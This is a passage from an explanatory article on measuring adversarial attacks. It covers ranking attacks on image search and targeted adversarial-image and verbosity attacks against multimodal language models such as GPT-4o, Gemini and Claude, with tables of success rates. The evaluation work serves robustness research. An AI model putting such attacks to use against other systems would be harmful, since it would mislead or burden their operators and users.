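| Fooling rate at 10 | 30% |
| Fooling rate at 50 | Between 0% and 30% |
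| Median rank | 3 |
| Mean rank | Between 5.3 and 302 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Between 0.413 and 0.440 |

The top-k fooling rates are exact for k up to the length of the list. The median rank is also exact, because the true class is on the list for more than half the images. The mean rank is almost useless, and it has no upper bound if the service doesn't disclose how many labels it has. The mean reciprocal rank can still be estimated closely, because an image whose true class falls below tenth place adds at most 1/11 to the sum.

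Another option is to cap every rank at one place past the end of the list. For a list of $m$ labels, the capped mean is

$$1 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(k)$$

which is 5.3 in the example. It's an exact summary of the fooling rates from 1 to $m$, but two capped means are comparable only if $m$ is the same.

Lists that end at a minimum score vary in length between images. If an answer has four labels and the true class is missing, the attack succeeded at every $k$ up to 4, but its result at 5 is unknown. An attack can also remove the true class from the answer without changing its rank. For example, a service with a 50% cut-off returns nothing if all the scores fall below 50%, even if the true class still has the highest score. Researchers should record the length of each list and the service's cut-off.

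### Search results

An image search engine outputs a ranking of items by their similarity to a query. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) measured attacks that raise or lower an item in this ranking. They divided the item's rank by the number of items to get a normalised rank, with values near 0% at the top and 100% at the bottom. A randomly chosen item starts at about 50% on average. For attacks that lower an item, they chose close matches to the query, which started at about 2%.

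The tests measured transfer between three networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits: LeNet, a small convolutional network called C2F1, and ResNet-18. The table gives the average normalised rank after attacks that altered an item to raise it from a rank of 50%.

| Source | LeNet as victim | C2F1 as victim | ResNet-18 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16.6% | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| C2F1 | 28.6% | 2.1% | 31.3% |
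| ResNet-18 | 24.4% | 27.0% | 2.2% |

The attacks transfer, since every average is well below 50%. But even the best transferred result, 24.4%, is about 2,440th place among MNIST's 10,000 test images. That would not help a seller get a product onto the first page of results, unless some items rose much further than the average.

Attacks built on C2F1 to lower an item's rank moved its average position from 2.1% to 93.9% of the way down the ranking on C2F1, but only to 9.3% on ResNet-18. Each digit appears in about a tenth of the test images, so an item at 9.3% can still rank ahead of nearly every image of a different digit. The 9.3% average could also come from a few items that fell a long way.

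Normalised rank makes collections of different sizes easier to compare, but users look at a fixed number of results. A normalised rank of 1% is 100th place among 10,000 items and 10,000th among a million. The share of attacked items that enter or leave the first $k$ results better reflects what users see.

### Answers in free text

A multimodal language model can take an image and answer in ordinary sentences. It has no fixed set of labels, so attackers usually aim for a meaning instead of a class, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their study covers recent commercial models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a typical test, the attacker chooses a target image and alters a second image so that the victim describes the second as if it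 were the target.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, measured success in two ways. They labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the victim's description of the adversarial image. They also had the victim describe the target image and used a language model to score how similar the two descriptions were, counting a score above 0.3 as a success. The source models were three versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives the results for 100 images.

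| Victim | At least one keyword | At least half | All keywords | Similarity above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 53% | 15% | 95% |
| o1 | 83% | 67% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 16% | 3% | 37% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle is the share of descriptions whose similarity to the target's description was above 0.3. On GPT-4o, only 13% of the descriptions contained every keyword. "95% success" here means that 95% of the descriptions were somewhat like the target's, which is a much looser test than requiring a classifier to rank the target class first.

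The similarity count works like a top-one success rate because it reduces each answer to a yes or no. The three keyword levels are more like success rates at several values of $k$, and they can separate attacks that look similar on the easiest test. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) reports rates of 92%, 76% and 27% on GPT-4o for one, two and three keywords. The one-keyword rate is modestly higher than Li and colleagues', while the three-keyword rate is twice theirs.

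Keyword rates need a baseline, just as fooling rates do. In Li and colleagues' tests of an older attack, AttackVLM, GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword on 8% of images, whether the budget was 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. The attack probably had almost no effect, and the matches came from words that suited both images. Checking the victim's descriptions of the clean images for the same keywords would show how many matches occur by chance.

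*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports average similarity alongside the success rate. Like mean rank, average similarity gives partial credit. Higher similarity to the target's description is better for a targeted attack, while lower similarity to the original description is better for an untargeted one. The two measures can differ even on which victim is more vulnerable. Li and colleagues' attack had a slightly higher targeted success rate on InternVL3-8B than on GLM-4.1V-9B (13.8% and 13.4%), but a lower average similarity (0.19 and 0.20).

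The success rate and the average similarity usually come from the same judging model, so any bias in the judge affects both. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) therefore adds keyword matching as a check that does not need a judge. The check avoids a judge only if the matching is mechanical. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether the keywords matched, then reviewed 20% of its decisions by hand.

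Similarity to the target also doesn't measure whether the victim still recognises the original image. A description that mentions both the original dog and the target's cake could count as a success, like an answer from a cloud service that contains both classes. Conversely, some failed attacks still disrupt the victim. Li and colleagues examined failed examples from SSA-CWA, another earlier attack, and found vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 21% of GPT-4o's answers and 75% of Gemini 2.0's. A targeted success rate counts these answers as failures, just as it would a perfect description of the original image.

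*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tries to make models produce very long answers rather than change what the answers mean. Long answers use up the operator's computing time. The paper measures transfer by the average number of words. On 50 images, its examples produced answers 22.7% longer on GPT-4o and 30.6% longer on Gemini 2.5 Pro than those of an earlier attack. Word count is a graded measure and doesn't require a judge, but a few extremely long answers can dominate the average, just as a few extreme ranks can dominate the mean rank.
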